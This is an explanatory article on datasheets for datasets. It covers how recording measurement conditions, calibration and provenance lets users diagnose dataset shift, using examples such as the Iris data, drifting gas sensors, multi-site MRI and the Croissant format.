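# Datasheets for datasets: recording measurement conditions and provenance so that dataset shift can be detected

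## Datasets as records of measurement

A datasheet is a structured document that accompanies a dataset. It describes why people gathered the data, what the dataset contains, how they measured, labelled and processed it, which uses suit it, and who maintains it. The idea comes from machine learning, in which a program derives a rule (a model) from examples instead of following one that a person wrote. The field had no standard way to document its data, even though a model is unlikely to work well in a setting that does not match the data behind it. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues therefore proposed datasheets in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2020), having circulated a first draft in March 2018.

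### The parts of a dataset

In 1936 the statistician Ronald Fisher published measurements of 150 iris flowers that the botanist Edgar Anderson had collected, and people have used the table to practise classification methods ever since. Each flower is an instance, or one row of the table. Its four features are the length and width of a sepal and of a petal, in centimetres. Its label, the answer a model has to predict, is its species (setosa, versicolor or virginica), and there are 50 flowers of each species. The first row is 5.1, 3.5, 1.4, 0.2, setosa. In formulas, x stands for the features of an instance and y for its label. In other datasets, an instance may be a photograph, with the brightness of each pixel as its features, or a hospital patient, with a set of laboratory results as features.

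Developers usually divide the instances into a training part, from which the program derives its model, and a test part, which they hold back to score the model on examples not used to build it. Without this division, the score tends to be too high. Mardia (2023), in *Fisher's Pioneering work on Discriminant Analysis and its Impact on AI*, tried four methods on the two sepal measurements alone. They correctly classified between 117 and 127 of the 150 flowers, but those same flowers had been used to derive the rules. A test part removes this bias, but not an error that both parts share. If one person measured every flower with the same badly printed ruler, the test score will look fine, and the problem will appear only when someone uses the model with measurements from a better ruler.

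### Values and the conditions behind them

Every value in a dataset results from a measurement that a person or device made under certain conditions. Anderson reported these conditions unusually well for two of the three iris species, setosa and versicolor. The flowers came from one pasture, and one person picked them on a single day and measured them with the same apparatus. Mardia notes that the virginica flowers came from a different colony, and Unwin and Kleinman seem to have traced the source of the data only in 2021. The average petal is 4.26 cm long in versicolor and 5.55 cm in virginica. Most of that difference is presumably due to species, but some could be due to location. How much cannot be determined from the 150 rows, because none of the virginica flowers came from the pasture where the versicolor flowers grew.

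Labelling is comparable to measurement. A botanist assigns a plant to a species by some procedure and with some chance of error. Metrology, the science of measurement, long concentrated on quantities, but the draft fourth edition of its standard vocabulary, ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), has a new chapter on properties that have no order or size, such as species or blood group. The draft keeps the word "measurement" for quantities and calls the assignment of a class an "examination", but it defines uncertainty, calibration and traceability for examinations too, so a label needs much the same record as a length.

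*Measurement conditions* are all the circumstances of a measurement that can alter the value obtained: the instrument and its settings, the surroundings, the time, the order of the measurements and the person who made them. A bathroom scale may show different weights on tiles and on thick carpet, even though the weight of the person standing on it has not changed. The vocabulary maintained by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) calls many of these conditions *influence quantities*. An influence quantity does not affect the quantity being measured, but it does affect the relation between the instrument's indication and the measurement result. One of the JCGM's examples is the temperature of a micrometer, a fine gauge for lengths, because a warm micrometer misreads the length of a rod. The temperature of the rod itself is not an influence quantity here, because it changes the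 rod's actual length, and the definition of the length to be measured may have to specify it.

Measurement conditions can also change in the middle of a series. The University of Queensland's *Historical Data Sets* includes the 29 values for the mean density of the Earth that Henry Cavendish obtained in 1798 with a torsion balance, an apparatus that measures very weak forces by the twisting of a wire. After six observations, Cavendish replaced the suspension wire with a stiffer one. Without a record of this change, a reader would have no reason to compare the first six values with the other 23 and would treat any difference between the two groups as scatter.

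*Calibration* ties an instrument's readings to known values. In JCGM's definition, the first step establishes how the instrument's indications relate to the values provided by measurement standards, with the uncertainties of both, and the second uses that relation to obtain results from later indications. A cook who puts a 500-gram brass weight on a kitchen scale and reads 510, then a 1,000-gram weight and reads 1,020, has done the first step. Dividing every later reading by 1.02 is the second. The relation holds only under the conditions of the comparison. Electropedia's *influence quantity* (2001), from the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), states that assigning a result requires knowing whether the relevant influence quantities lay within the specified range. A calibration record therefore needs to include these conditions as well as the correction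 factor.

*Sensor drift* is a gradual change in an instrument's response to the same input. If the spring in the kitchen scale weakens over the years, the brass weight that once read 510 will read 525. JCGM's *instrumental drift* is narrower than everyday speech might suggest. It excludes changes in the quantity measured or in a recognised influence quantity, such as temperature, so a scale that reads wrongly only in a cold kitchen has not drifted. To distinguish drift from the effect of temperature, the cook needs the brass weight, a thermometer and a dated note of each reading.

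### Provenance and processing history

What happens to values after they are measured also matters. *Provenance* is the traceable record of where data came from and what people did to them. *Processing history* is the part of that record that lists, in order, the operations between the instrument and the published file. For example, a phone may brighten a photograph, its owner may crop it, and a messaging service may compress it. The phone also alters the sensor's signal before it displays a picture, which is one reason people disagree about what counts as "raw" data. The record should include the order of operations because it can change the result. Averaging 1.4 and 1.6 and then rounding to a whole number gives 2, whereas rounding first and then averaging gives 1.5.

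The Iris dataset had no such record, and copies of it came to differ. Bezdek, Keller and colleagues (1999), in *Will the Real Iris Data Please Stand Up?*, found that two textbooks printed different petal lengths for flower number 90, 4 cm in one and 5 cm in the other. In September 1998 they downloaded the copy in the University of California, Irvine (UCI) Machine Learning Repository and found two more rows that differed from Fisher's table. They also knew of several papers that used data with every value multiplied by ten and discussed it as if it were the original. Perhaps a thousand papers had used the dataset by then, and they found it nearly impossible to establish which version other people's results were based on. The repository's *Iris* page now has a notice giving the correct values for the two rows.

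A wrong digit in three or four cells will hardly change a comparison of methods. Multiplying the measurements by ten is more dangerous. Setosa petals in Fisher's table are between 1.0 and 1.9 cm long and those of the other species are at least 3 cm, so a model may well have learned to classify any flower with a petal under 2.5 cm as a setosa. In the multiplied data the smallest petal length is 10, so such a model will never classify a flower as a setosa, even though the flowers are the same.

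### Dataset shift

The general name for this sort of trouble is *dataset shift*: a difference between the distribution of the data behind a model and that of the data to which people later apply it. Write p(x, y) for the joint distribution, that is, for how often each combination of features and label occurs. Dataset shift is then

p_train(x, y) ≠ p_test(x, y),

where "test" stands for any later data, including those from everyday use. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* credits the term to Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, and lists rival names from other studies, "concept shift" and "fracture points" among them.

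Dataset shift does harm because a training program picks the rule with the lowest average error on the training examples. *SHIFT15M* (Kimura, Nakamura and Saito, 2021) states the assumption behind this method, that the average error on the training examples matches the expected error on new data if both follow the same distribution. When the distributions differ, a low training error no longer guarantees a low error on the new data.

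The joint distribution factorises in two ways,

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y),

where p(y | x) is the probability of a label given the features. The three standard kinds of shift differ in which factor moves.

In *covariate shift*, the distribution of the features changes but their relation to the label does not: p_train(x) ≠ p_test(x), while p_train(y | x) = p_test(y | x). The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a model that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and is then tested on cartoons. A cartoon cat still has the label "cat", but it looks unlike anything in the training set. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives a less obvious example, in which wages rise across an economy and a lender's old model that rates people by income gradually stops working.

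*Label shift*, also known as prior probability shift or target shift, is a change in how common the labels are: p_train(y) ≠ p_test(y), while p_train(x | y) = p_test(x | y). Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026), in *dashi*, a software library for studying shifts in health data, give the example of a disease whose incidence varies with the season. Suppose that 80% of people with influenza cough, as do 10% of people without it. If 5% of a clinic's visitors have influenza in summer, about 30% of those who cough have it. If 20% of visitors have it in winter, 67% of those who cough do. The symptoms of influenza are the same in both seasons, but p(y | x) rises with p(y), so a model trained on summer data will underestimate the probability that a coughing visitor has influenza in winter. Label shift can greatly increase a model's error. When Kimura and colleagues predicted how many "likes"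 outfits on a fashion site would receive, the error of an uncorrected model rose from 9.36 without label shift to 48.84 at the largest shift they tried.

*Concept shift* is a change in how the label depends on the features, so that p_train(y | x) ≠ p_test(y | x) while p_train(x) = p_test(x). *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of two newspaper editors in different cities who may receive the same articles but classify them differently as local or world news because of where their newspapers are.

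Writers define this last kind of shift differently. The definition above requires p(x) to stay fixed, but Kimura and colleagues use "concept drift" for any change in p(y | x) or p(x | y), which would include the influenza example. The distinctions matter in practice because a remedy for one kind of shift may not work for another. Under covariate shift, a developer can weight each training example by p_test(x) / p_train(x), so that examples typical of the new data count for more. This is sound because p(y | x) has stayed the same. For concept shift, *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) reported no known method in quantification, the task of estimating how common each class is in a dataset.

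None of the formulas includes the cause of the shift. Fernández-Narro and colleagues give both a change in patient demographics and a change in laboratory testing protocols as examples of covariate shift. In the first case the patients are different, while in the second the patients may be the same but the laboratory measures them differently. The second case is called acquisition shift (its counterpart for labels is annotation shift). New patients may call for new training data, whereas a new protocol may need only a conversion factor. In the iris example, anyone would guess that a 14 cm petal is a units error. But if the factor had been 1.02, as on the cook's scale, a user who had only the numbers could not have told whether the ruler was faulty or a good summer had produced larger petals.

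### The electronic component as a model

Gebru and colleagues took the name and idea of datasheets for datasets from electronics, where every component, however simple, comes with a datasheet. Their example is the capacitor, a part that stores electric charge. All types of capacitor share one idealised mathematical model, but real capacitors depart from it in various ways, and how much a departure matters depends on the circuit. The datasheet lists the part's operating characteristics, the maker's test results and the recommended uses, so that a buyer can judge whether the part will work in a particular circuit. International standards, from the IEC among others, cover manufacturing conditions, characteristics and tests. A datasheet for a dataset gives users of the data similar information through its makers' answers to a list of questions.

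The comparison is weak in one respect, because an engineer who doubts a datasheet can test the capacitor, but nobody can go back to Anderson's pasture and measure the same flowers again. For many datasets, later users can learn about the conditions of measurement only from the written record. Gebru and colleagues did not intend their datasheets to track provenance or versions, or to prove what a dataset contains, so a completed form does not guarantee that the needed facts are in it. What must the makers of a dataset write down so that a later user can tell that the data have changed, and why?

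## Why missing measurement conditions make drift hard to diagnose

A recorded value depends both on the thing measured and on the way someone measured it. Let z be the true state, such as the concentration of a gas in a chamber, and x the number in the file. The readings in a dataset then follow the distribution

p(x) = ∫ p(x | z) p(z) dz.

Here p(z) describes how often each true state occurs, and p(x | z) describes the measuring process by giving how likely each reading is when the true state is z. The integral sums over all true states. A user who has only the readings can estimate p(x), the left side of the equation. If p(x) changes, the user cannot tell from the readings alone whether p(z), p(x | z) or both changed.

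Collecting more readings does not help diagnose drift when the measurement conditions are missing. Suppose an instrument multiplies the true state z by a gain g, so that the reading is x = gz. Doubling every true state and halving the gain produces the same readings. With a million rows, a user would know the distribution of readings, p(x), almost perfectly and still could not tell the two situations apart. Statisticians call this a failure of identification, and only information from outside the readings can resolve it.

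A record of the measurement conditions is one source of such information. If c denotes the conditions, the measuring process becomes p(x | z, c). A user who knows c for each row can compare readings taken under the same conditions and check whether the conditions changed when the readings did. But even a complete log of temperatures and settings may look the same before and after instrumental drift in JCGM's narrow sense. To detect such drift, someone has to measure something whose value they already know.

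### A rise from 2.0 to 2.3 volts

Suppose a sensor's average reading rises from 2.0 V to 2.3 V over a few months. Either the quantity being measured or the sensor's gain may have risen by 15%. The spread of the readings doesn't show which, because a 15% rise in every true value or in the gain would increase the standard deviation from 0.20 V to 0.23 V. To find out, someone can remeasure a reference of known, stable size and compare the result with its earlier reading of 1.00 V, provided that someone recorded it.

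| | The quantity rose by 15% | The gain rose by 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Average reading, before and after | 2.0 V, 2.3 V | 2.0 V, 2.3 V |
| Reference reading, before and after | 1.00 V, 1.00 V | 1.00 V, 1.15 V |
| Response | No repair | Recalibrate, dividing later readings by 1.15 |

Guessing the wrong cause leaves an error in the data. If the quantity rose, dividing by 1.15 brings the average back to 2.0 V and erases a real change. If the gain rose and nobody recalibrates, the file shows an increase that never happened. Both can also rise together. A reference reading of 1.05 V would mean that the gain rose by 5% and the quantity by about 9.5%, since 2.3 / 1.05 is 2.19.

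Correcting with a single reference still assumes that the error is proportional to the reading. A sensor that adds 0.15 V to every reading would also read 1.15 V on the reference, but the corrected average would then be 2.15 V, a rise of only 7.5%. A second, larger reference would distinguish the two errors. If the sensor used to read 3.00 V on that reference, it would now read 3.45 V with the higher gain and 3.15 V with the constant offset.

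### When the order of measurement hides the cause

The same ambiguity can arise inside a single dataset. Suppose that a laboratory measures gas A in January, with an average response of 1.0, and gas B in June, with an average response of 1.6. Let a and b be the responses that the sensor would have given to the two gases in January, and let d be its drift from January to June. The laboratory then knows that

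(b + d) − a = 0.6,

which is one equation for two unknowns, the difference between the gases (b − a) and the drift d. The gas and the month are *confounded*: they vary together, so nobody can separate their effects.

Measuring gas A again in June would separate the drift from the difference between the gases. If the new reading is 1.5, the drift is 0.5, and only 0.1 of the original 0.6 difference is due to the gas. This assumes that drift adds the same amount to both readings. If drift multiplies the response instead, gas B would have read about 1.07 in January and the difference due to the gas would be 0.07, so drift accounts for most of the 0.6 under either assumption.

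Without the repeat, a model trained on these data could look excellent. A rule that labels everything above 1.3 "gas B" would classify nearly all the samples correctly, including those in a test set drawn at random from the same two months. In June, it would also label gas A "gas B". A well-known gas dataset recorded in a wind tunnel has a similar problem.

A better order of measurement can prevent this confusion. *Drift*, an entry in the handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a "drift-free" design as the simplest remedy for short-term drift in comparison measurements. One such design measures the two gases in the order A, B, B, A. If the instrument drifts by d at each step, the four readings are a, b + d, b + 2d and a + 3d. Both gases then have an average drift of 1.5d, which cancels when one average is subtracted from the other. This works only if the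 drift is linear, and a later user can rely on it only if the dataset gives the order.

Biologists face the confounded design on a large scale when they measure thousands of genes, proteins or other molecules at once, because results differ between batches. In *Correcting batch effects in large-scale multiomics studies*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared seven correction methods on cell material from a father, a mother and their identical twin daughters. One twin's material served as the reference, and the other three people were the groups to tell apart. In the balanced design, each of 15 batches contained one sample from every person. In the confounded design, each of the three people had five batches, which contained only that person's samples and the reference.

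Two common methods failed in the confounded design: mean-centring, which subtracts each batch's average from its values, and ComBat, a statistical correction widely used in genomics. When Yu and colleagues grouped the corrected samples by similarity, both methods scored a perfect 1 in the balanced design and about 0, no better than chance, in the confounded one. In the gas example, mean-centring fails because subtracting the January average from gas A and the June average from gas B leaves both at zero, which removes the difference between the gases along with the drift.

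Dividing each value by the reference sample's value from the same batch worked in both designs. Yu and colleagues write a measured value as I = f(C), where C is the amount of the molecule and f is the response of the measuring process, which they assume is linear and constant within a batch. If the response is proportional (I = kC), k cancels in the ratio of sample to reference, leaving the ratio of the two amounts. Three reference samples in a batch of 96 add about 3.2% to the cost. But the reference has to stay the same across batches, and nobody can add one to a dataset that already exists.

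Surrogate variable analysis, which uses no reference sample, also did well on several of the confounded tests. This is a partial exception to the argument, but the user must specify which group differences to preserve, and the method may remove real differences that the user did not specify. The study design probably helped too. Each person had five batches, so comparing one person's batches gives some information about batch effects, whereas the gas laboratory has only one January and one June.

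People can serve as references too. Yamashita, Yahata and colleagues (2019), in *Harmonization of resting-state functional MRI data across multiple imaging sites*, studied brain scans of 805 people, some with psychiatric disorders, from nine sites. They wanted to separate *measurement bias*, which comes from scanners and settings, from *sampling bias*, which comes from differences between the people at each site. They could not do this with the main dataset because each site had scanned its own participants on its own equipment. So nine healthy men travelled to 12 sites, including the original nine, and were scanned in a total of 411 sessions. Since the same men visited every site, consistent differences between the sites' scans of them had to come from the measurements.

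Across the connections between brain regions, the effect of measurement bias had a larger standard deviation (0.041) than the effects of schizophrenia (0.038), depression (0.033) and autism (0.030). Every participant with autism came from a single site, so a model trained to recognise autism in the uncorrected scans might partly have learned to recognise a scanner. The phase-encoding direction, a setting that affects how the image is distorted, contributed more to measurement bias than the manufacturer, the receiving coil or the scanner model, so a record that gives only the make and model would omit the most influential condition. Subtracting the estimated bias reduced measurement bias by 29%, which is useful but leaves most of it uncorrected.

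### Five shifts and their diagrams

The examples so far concern the readings, but a model also depends on labels, which add more places where a change can occur. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, use diagrams to track these places. Each variable is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means the first directly causes the second. X is the image, Y is the label, and Z is the patient's anatomy, which nobody observes directly. The anatomy always causes the image, so every diagram contains Z → X.

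The position of Y depends on how people obtained the label. If a radiologist outlines a tumour on the scan, the image causes the label, and the diagram is Z → X → Y. If a laboratory diagnoses cancer from a tissue sample, the disease affects the anatomy and, through it, the image, so the diagram is Y → Z → X. Castro and colleagues suggest a simple test: would editing the image beforehand have changed the label? Editing a scan could change a radiologist's outline, but it would not change a laboratory result. Each diagram corresponds to a way of factorising the joint distribution:

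Z → X → Y: p(x, y, z) = p(z) p(x | z) p(y | x)

Y → Z → X: p(x, y, z) = p(y) p(z | y) p(x | z)

Castro and colleagues represent dataset shift by adding a square node D, which is 0 for the training data and 1 for the test data. An arrow from D to a variable means that the process producing that variable differs between the two datasets. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) stress in an earlier version of the paper that a missing arrow is a strong assumption, in this case that the process is the same in both datasets. Together, the two factorisations have five different factors, and each shift is a change in one of them.

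| Shift | Factor that changes | Example | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | p(z), with labels made from images | Patients are older | Often none, if the training data cover the new patients |
| Annotation | p(y \| x) | A hospital uses another grading scale | Calibrate the labels or label again |
| Prevalence | p(y), with labels that cause images | A disease is more common | Reweight by the new frequency of each label |
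| Manifestation | p(z \| y) | A disease affects the anatomy differently | None without strong assumptions |
| Acquisition | p(x \| z), in either diagram | A hospital buys another scanner | Align and normalise images, or adapt the model |

Population and prevalence shift are the easiest to correct. In population shift, the relation between image and label stays the same, so a good model remains valid, though not necessarily for kinds of anatomy missing from the training data. In prevalence shift, the images typical of each label stay the same, so a developer who knows the new frequency of the disease, perhaps from an epidemiological study, can adjust the model as in the influenza example. If the frequency is unknown, the developer may be able to estimate it from the model's predictions and its known pattern of errors.

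Annotation and manifestation shift are harder to correct. If two hospitals label the same image differently, the images alone cannot show which convention a user wants. If a disease looks different in the new patients, the old examples do not show how. For acquisition shift, developers commonly resample images to the same resolution and put their brightness on a common scale. They may also use domain adaptation, a family of methods that adjust a model to data from a new setting. Castro and colleagues warn that domain adaptation can fail or even do harm if the frequency of the labels has also changed, so this correction depends on knowing what else is different.

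Population and prevalence shift correspond roughly to covariate and label shift, and annotation shift to concept shift. The new scheme has the advantage of including z, which separates a change in the patients from a change of scanner. Several shifts can also occur together. Castro and colleagues imagine a model trained on research scans from a 3-tesla scanner, mostly of younger men, then used in clinics with 1.5-tesla scanners and a different mix of ages. The model might learn to predict the risk of prostate cancer from image quality.

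Nobody can draw these diagrams from the pixels alone. The 2019 version lists the facts needed, including the device, vendor and protocol, the patients' characteristics and how the study selected them, and the annotation method and policy. Without these facts, a user has to guess where the arrows from D go, and each guess leads to a different correction.

### The 2026 framework for healthcare

*A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning from images to clinical data in general. It begins with a hypothetical model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and works well at one hospital but badly at another. The inputs have different distributions at the two hospitals, so investigators reweight the training examples, but the predictions hardly improve. The investigators then find that the hospitals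 use different monitoring equipment, and that they should have calibrated the measurements instead.

Suppose the second hospital's thermometers read 0.5 °C too high, so a patient at 38.0 °C is recorded at 38.5 °C. Reweighting does not correct this error. It gives more influence to training patients with a reading of 38.5 °C, but those patients really had that temperature, so the model still assigns the new patient the risk of someone with a higher fever. Subtracting 0.5 °C from the second hospital's readings fixes the error, but only someone who knows about the thermometers would think to do it.

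Butler and colleagues group shifts by their source instead of their formula. *Population-level shifts* concern the patients, such as their age or severity of illness. *Exposure, selection and observation-level shifts* arise from how hospitals admit, treat and measure patients. *Definition-level shifts* change what the data mean, as when doctors replaced the inflammation-based Sepsis-2 criteria with the Sepsis-3 criteria, which are based on organ dysfunction. The groups can overlap, and Butler and colleagues think combined shifts are usual in healthcare.

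Their procedure has four stages. The developers choose what to predict, from which inputs and in which settings; draw a causal graph that marks the expected shifts; check whether enough stable inputs remain for a useful model; and choose a deployment strategy. In one example, a model predicts severe dementia within two years from the biomarker p-tau217 and prescriptions for the drug donepezil. Some clinics prescribe donepezil early and others only when symptoms are advanced, so a prescription indicates a different stage of disease at different clinics. By default, the developers leave out the prescription and use only the biomarker. If data from the new clinic are available beforehand, they can keep the prescription and adjust for that clinic's prescribing policy.

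The framework offers guidance rather than an algorithm. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that causal graphs of real systems are often incomplete or wrong, and that workflows and professional norms may be hard to describe this way. Their three cases illustrate the framework but do not show that developers who follow its four stages build better models.

*The silent trial* (2022) describes a model that assessed images of young children's kidneys. Its performance fell sharply in a silent trial, in which developers run a model on new patients without letting it influence their care. The team had three possible explanations. The new patients were younger, at 35 weeks on average instead of 61. More of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side, 42% instead of 36%. The processing of the input images had also changed, and the new images looked different even after the team had cropped and normalised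 them in the same way. Adding age and side to the model slightly improved one performance measure but none of the others. This makes the image processing a more likely cause but does not prove that it was responsible, since the adjustment may have been inadequate or the team may have missed another difference.

### Correcting drift from the data alone

Some methods adapt a model to a new instrument using only new, unlabelled data, which seems to make records of the measurement conditions unnecessary. *Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration* (Eastwood, Mason and colleagues, 2021) presents one for neural networks. Before deployment, the developer saves histograms of the features that the network computes from the training data. The method then adjusts the part of the network that computes these features until their histograms on data from the new instrument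 match the saved ones. The final part, which turns features into labels, stays the same.

In their experiments, this generally worked better than earlier methods that also do without the original data. It addresses *measurement shift*, which Eastwood and colleagues define as a shift that a developer can fix by restoring the original features. They state that it does not cover cases in which the meaning of a class changes, or in which the model relied on a shortcut that is absent from the new data. Matching the histograms also assumes that the true states are distributed much as before. For the sensor above, such a method would bring the average of 2.3 V back to 2.0 V whether the gain or the quantity had risen. It would therefore assume that the quantity had not changed, which the reference measurement was meant to check.

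Other methods use reference measurements without calling them that. Warner, Devaraj and Miikkulainen (2020), in *Using context to make gas classifiers robust to sensor drift*, aimed to extend the life of gas sensors without recalibrating them. Their data came from 16 sensors over 36 months, in ten consecutive batches. They gave a network labelled samples of each of five gases from every earlier batch as context. It identified the gases in the next batch with an average accuracy of 88.2%, compared with 86.9% for a similar network without this context. Its accuracy on the last batch was 76.3%. Warner and colleagues had to drop a sixth gas, toluene, partly because three batches contained no samples of it. The method therefore needs no new calibration, but it needs an ordered history of repeated measurements of known gases.

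*Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023) tested a correction for scanner changes in breast cancer screening. A new scanner can shift a model's scores so that the old threshold for flagging a case is no longer suitable. The method stretches and compresses the new scores until their cumulative distribution matches that of a reference set. On one unfamiliar scanner, this raised Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) from 0.295 to 0.651. On two others the index hardly changed, although the method largely restored the intended balance between missed cancers and false alarms. The correction could be fitted with as few as 250 unlabelled cases.

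The method assumes that cancer is about as common among the new patients as in the reference set, and that the model still ranks patients as well as before. If cancer became twice as common, the method would push the scores back towards their old distribution and hide part of the increase. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore advise against automatic recalibration when too little is known about the cause of a shift. They also fit the correction separately for each scanner, so using it requires a record of which scanner produced each image.

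## Choosing a documentation format

Each correction in the previous section depended on a recorded fact, such as which scanner produced an image or when someone measured a gas. Dataset makers can record such facts by answering a list of questions in prose, as Gebru and colleagues propose, by filling in fields that software can read, as in the newer Croissant format, or by doing both. Neither the list of questions nor Croissant's vocabulary for data collection has an entry for calibration, so people who work with instruments will have to add one whichever format they choose.

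### The datasheet template

The 2021 journal version of *Datasheets for Datasets* contains 50 questions in seven groups. The groups roughly follow the life of a dataset, and each ends with space for other comments.

| Group | Questions | Subject | When to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | 3 | Purpose, makers, funders | No set time |
| Composition | 15 | Instances, labels, gaps, errors, personal data | After collection |
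| Collection process | 11 | Methods, dates, sampling, consent | After collection |
| Preprocessing, cleaning, labelling | 3 | Operations, raw data, software | After this work |
| Uses | 5 | Past, possible and unsuitable uses | No set time |
| Distribution | 6 | Recipients, licence, restrictions | Before distribution |
| Maintenance | 7 | Contact, corrections, updates, old versions | Before distribution |

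In their 2020 draft, Gebru and colleagues recommend that dataset makers read all the questions before collecting any data, so that they can find problems while there is still time to act. For example, if the staff of the laboratory that measured gas A in January and gas B in June had read a question about validation in January, they might have planned to measure gas A again in June. If they first read it in July, they could only report that they had not done so.

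Gebru and colleagues include five questions that bear directly on measurement. They ask "Over what timeframe was the data collected?" and whether the data themselves date from that time, since a recent download may consist of old news articles. They ask what mechanisms or procedures collected the data, such as a "hardware apparatus or sensor" (the 2020 draft's wording), and "How were these mechanisms or procedures validated?" The composition group includes "Are there any errors, sources of noise, or redundancies in the dataset?" The processing group includes whether the makers kept the "raw" data as well as the processed version.

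Even if the gas laboratory answers all five questions honestly, a user can't tell from the answers that the gas and the month are confounded. The laboratory would report that it collected the data from January to June with a gas sensor that the manufacturer had tested, that the readings contain some electrical noise, and that it kept the original voltages.

None of the 50 questions in "Datasheets for Datasets" explicitly mentions calibration, instrument settings or the order of recording. The question about validation comes closest to calibration, but a dataset's maker could answer it by citing a one-off factory test. A question about relationships between instances could cover the order of recording, although its examples are film ratings and social network links. The gap may exist partly because Gebru and colleagues tried out their questions on two datasets whose makers did not have to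 calibrate an instrument. They used a set of film reviews sorted by sentiment and Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of face photographs.

Gebru and colleagues expect dataset makers to adapt their list of questions. They acknowledge in the 2020 draft that the most important facts about a dataset may be specific to its field and missing from the list. A laboratory that adds its own questions about calibration is therefore using the template as intended.

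The draft also sets limits on what a datasheet is for, in a passage that the journal version omits. Datasheets are not "intended for data provenance or version tracking", although a new version of a dataset should come with an updated datasheet. A user who needs the exact order of processing steps, or a list of changes between two versions, will need another record. Datasheets also do not serve as "verification or proof of a dataset's composition". If a maker writes that the sensor was stable throughout, the datasheet contains no test of that statement. Nor does a datasheet demonstrate construct validity, meaning that the data measure what their makers think they measure, though it may contain enough information to show that they do not.

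A new datasheet with each version is enough for a dataset that changes rarely. For a continuous stream, Gebru and colleagues expect dataset makers to change both the questions and the workflow, for instance by giving the number of instances per second instead of a total. Sensor networks often produce such streams, and a datasheet written in a network's first month will not cover a sensor replaced in the tenth.

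When Gebru and colleagues wrote a datasheet for the film reviews, which they had not collected, they marked some answers as unknown. This is a good habit for measurement conditions too. If an entry reads "Unknown whether the sensor was replaced", a user knows that a jump in the readings could have come from new equipment. If the entry is blank, the user can't tell whether the sensor stayed the same, nobody knows, or nobody thought about it.

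### Formats for particular kinds of data

For language data, Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed *data statements* in 2018. According to Gebru and colleagues, Bender and Friedman think it is worth recording, for example, the annotators' native language or socioeconomic status. These facts are measurement conditions for the labels and would help a user recognise annotation shift. Gebru and colleagues suggest adding Bender and Friedman's questions to a datasheet where they apply, so the maker of a text dataset can use both formats.

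*Data cards* are shorter than datasheets. Google released one with Open Images, a large collection of labelled photographs, and Gebru and colleagues describe it as a lightweight version of a datasheet. The Data Nutrition Label is also a summary, with entries such as the data's source, its licence and whether people assigned the labels. A busy team may only complete a short form, and short forms help users compare many datasets. But they are poorly suited to recording measurement conditions, which tend to be long, technical and different for each part of the data.

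Adapted datasheets also exist for health data and recorded speech. Dataset makers who start from one of these should check that it covers their equipment, including details such as scanner settings or microphone distance, and add questions if it does not. Some of these details may already be in the files, since medicine has its own metadata standards, such as DICOM for medical images. Gebru and colleagues suggest building such existing records into the datasheet.

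*Datasheets for Machine Learning Sensors* (Stewart, Warden and colleagues, 2023) returns to datasheets for electronic components. A machine-learning sensor contains a model and outputs only the model's conclusion, such as whether a person is in view, without passing on the camera image. Its datasheet combines the hardware specifications of an ordinary sensor datasheet with sections on privacy and security, the training data, the model and the environmental footprint. It also includes a test of the whole device under varying conditions, which none of the formats above has.

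Stewart and colleagues ran such a test on a person detector they had built. They mounted three identical sensors on a wall and had 38 volunteers stand 1, 3 and 5 metres away under several levels of lighting, measured with a light meter. One aim was to find out how much dataset shift the device's own camera introduced, since the model had been trained on other photographs. Lighting made little difference, perhaps because people stood out clearly in the test room, but accuracy fell sharply between 3 and 5 metres. A buyer who wants to monitor a long corridor can learn this from the datasheet before installing the detector.

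Stewart and colleagues did not record what the volunteers wore in the test, and they think clothing may have had a significant effect on the results. Their commercial partner obscured details of its data, model and training in its version of the datasheet to protect its intellectual property. The format describes a device, so it cannot replace a datasheet for a dataset collected with that device. But the dataset's makers can link to it for hardware details and focus on documenting the dates, places and settings of their measurements.

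### Croissant

Croissant is a format for describing a dataset in a machine-readable text file, separate from the data. The consortium MLCommons maintains it, and version 1.1 dates from January 2026. The file consists of named entries that list the dataset's files and specify how to extract records from them, what each field contains and its data type, so a program can load the data without new code. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) requires entries such as the name, description, licence, creator and date of publication. None of the required entries concerns measurement, so a valid Croissant file may contain nothing about how the values were obtained.

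Croissant does address one problem from the first section, the diverging copies of the Iris data. A Croissant description can include a *checksum* for each file, a short code computed from the file's contents. Changing a single digit in the file changes the code. With a checksum for an agreed copy of Fisher's table, anyone who had downloaded the faulty version could have found within seconds that it differed. They would not have learned which cells had changed or whether the change mattered, because even an added space changes the checksum.

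Version numbers need more care. MLCommons advises against changing the version of a continuously updated dataset, such as a file of stock prices that grows every day, just because new data have arrived. Under this advice, a weather station's dataset might keep its version number after someone replaces the thermometer, because the columns and units stay the same, even though every later temperature comes from a different instrument. The specification does permit a new version when an update greatly changes what the data mean to users, and replacing an instrument is a good reason to issue one.

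The main addition in version 1.1 of Croissant is provenance. The format now recommends PROV-O, a World Wide Web Consortium vocabulary for linking data to the activities that produced them and to the people or software responsible. Makers can attach such a record to a whole dataset, a file, a field or a single value, which allows more detail than datasheets were meant to hold. In one of the specification's examples, each label in an image dataset carries the identifier, age and gender of the person who assigned it. A laboratory could attach a sensor's serial number to each reading in the same way. Roschewitz and colleagues' correction for scanners requires this kind of record.

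MLCommons (2026), announcing the new version, described the result as a detailed audit trail. Provenance is optional, however, and the trail includes only what people or programs enter. Makers can also add terms from other vocabularies, such as a calibration term from their own field, but the specification leaves their interpretation to whoever uses the file. A program might therefore load the readings correctly but ignore their calibration date.

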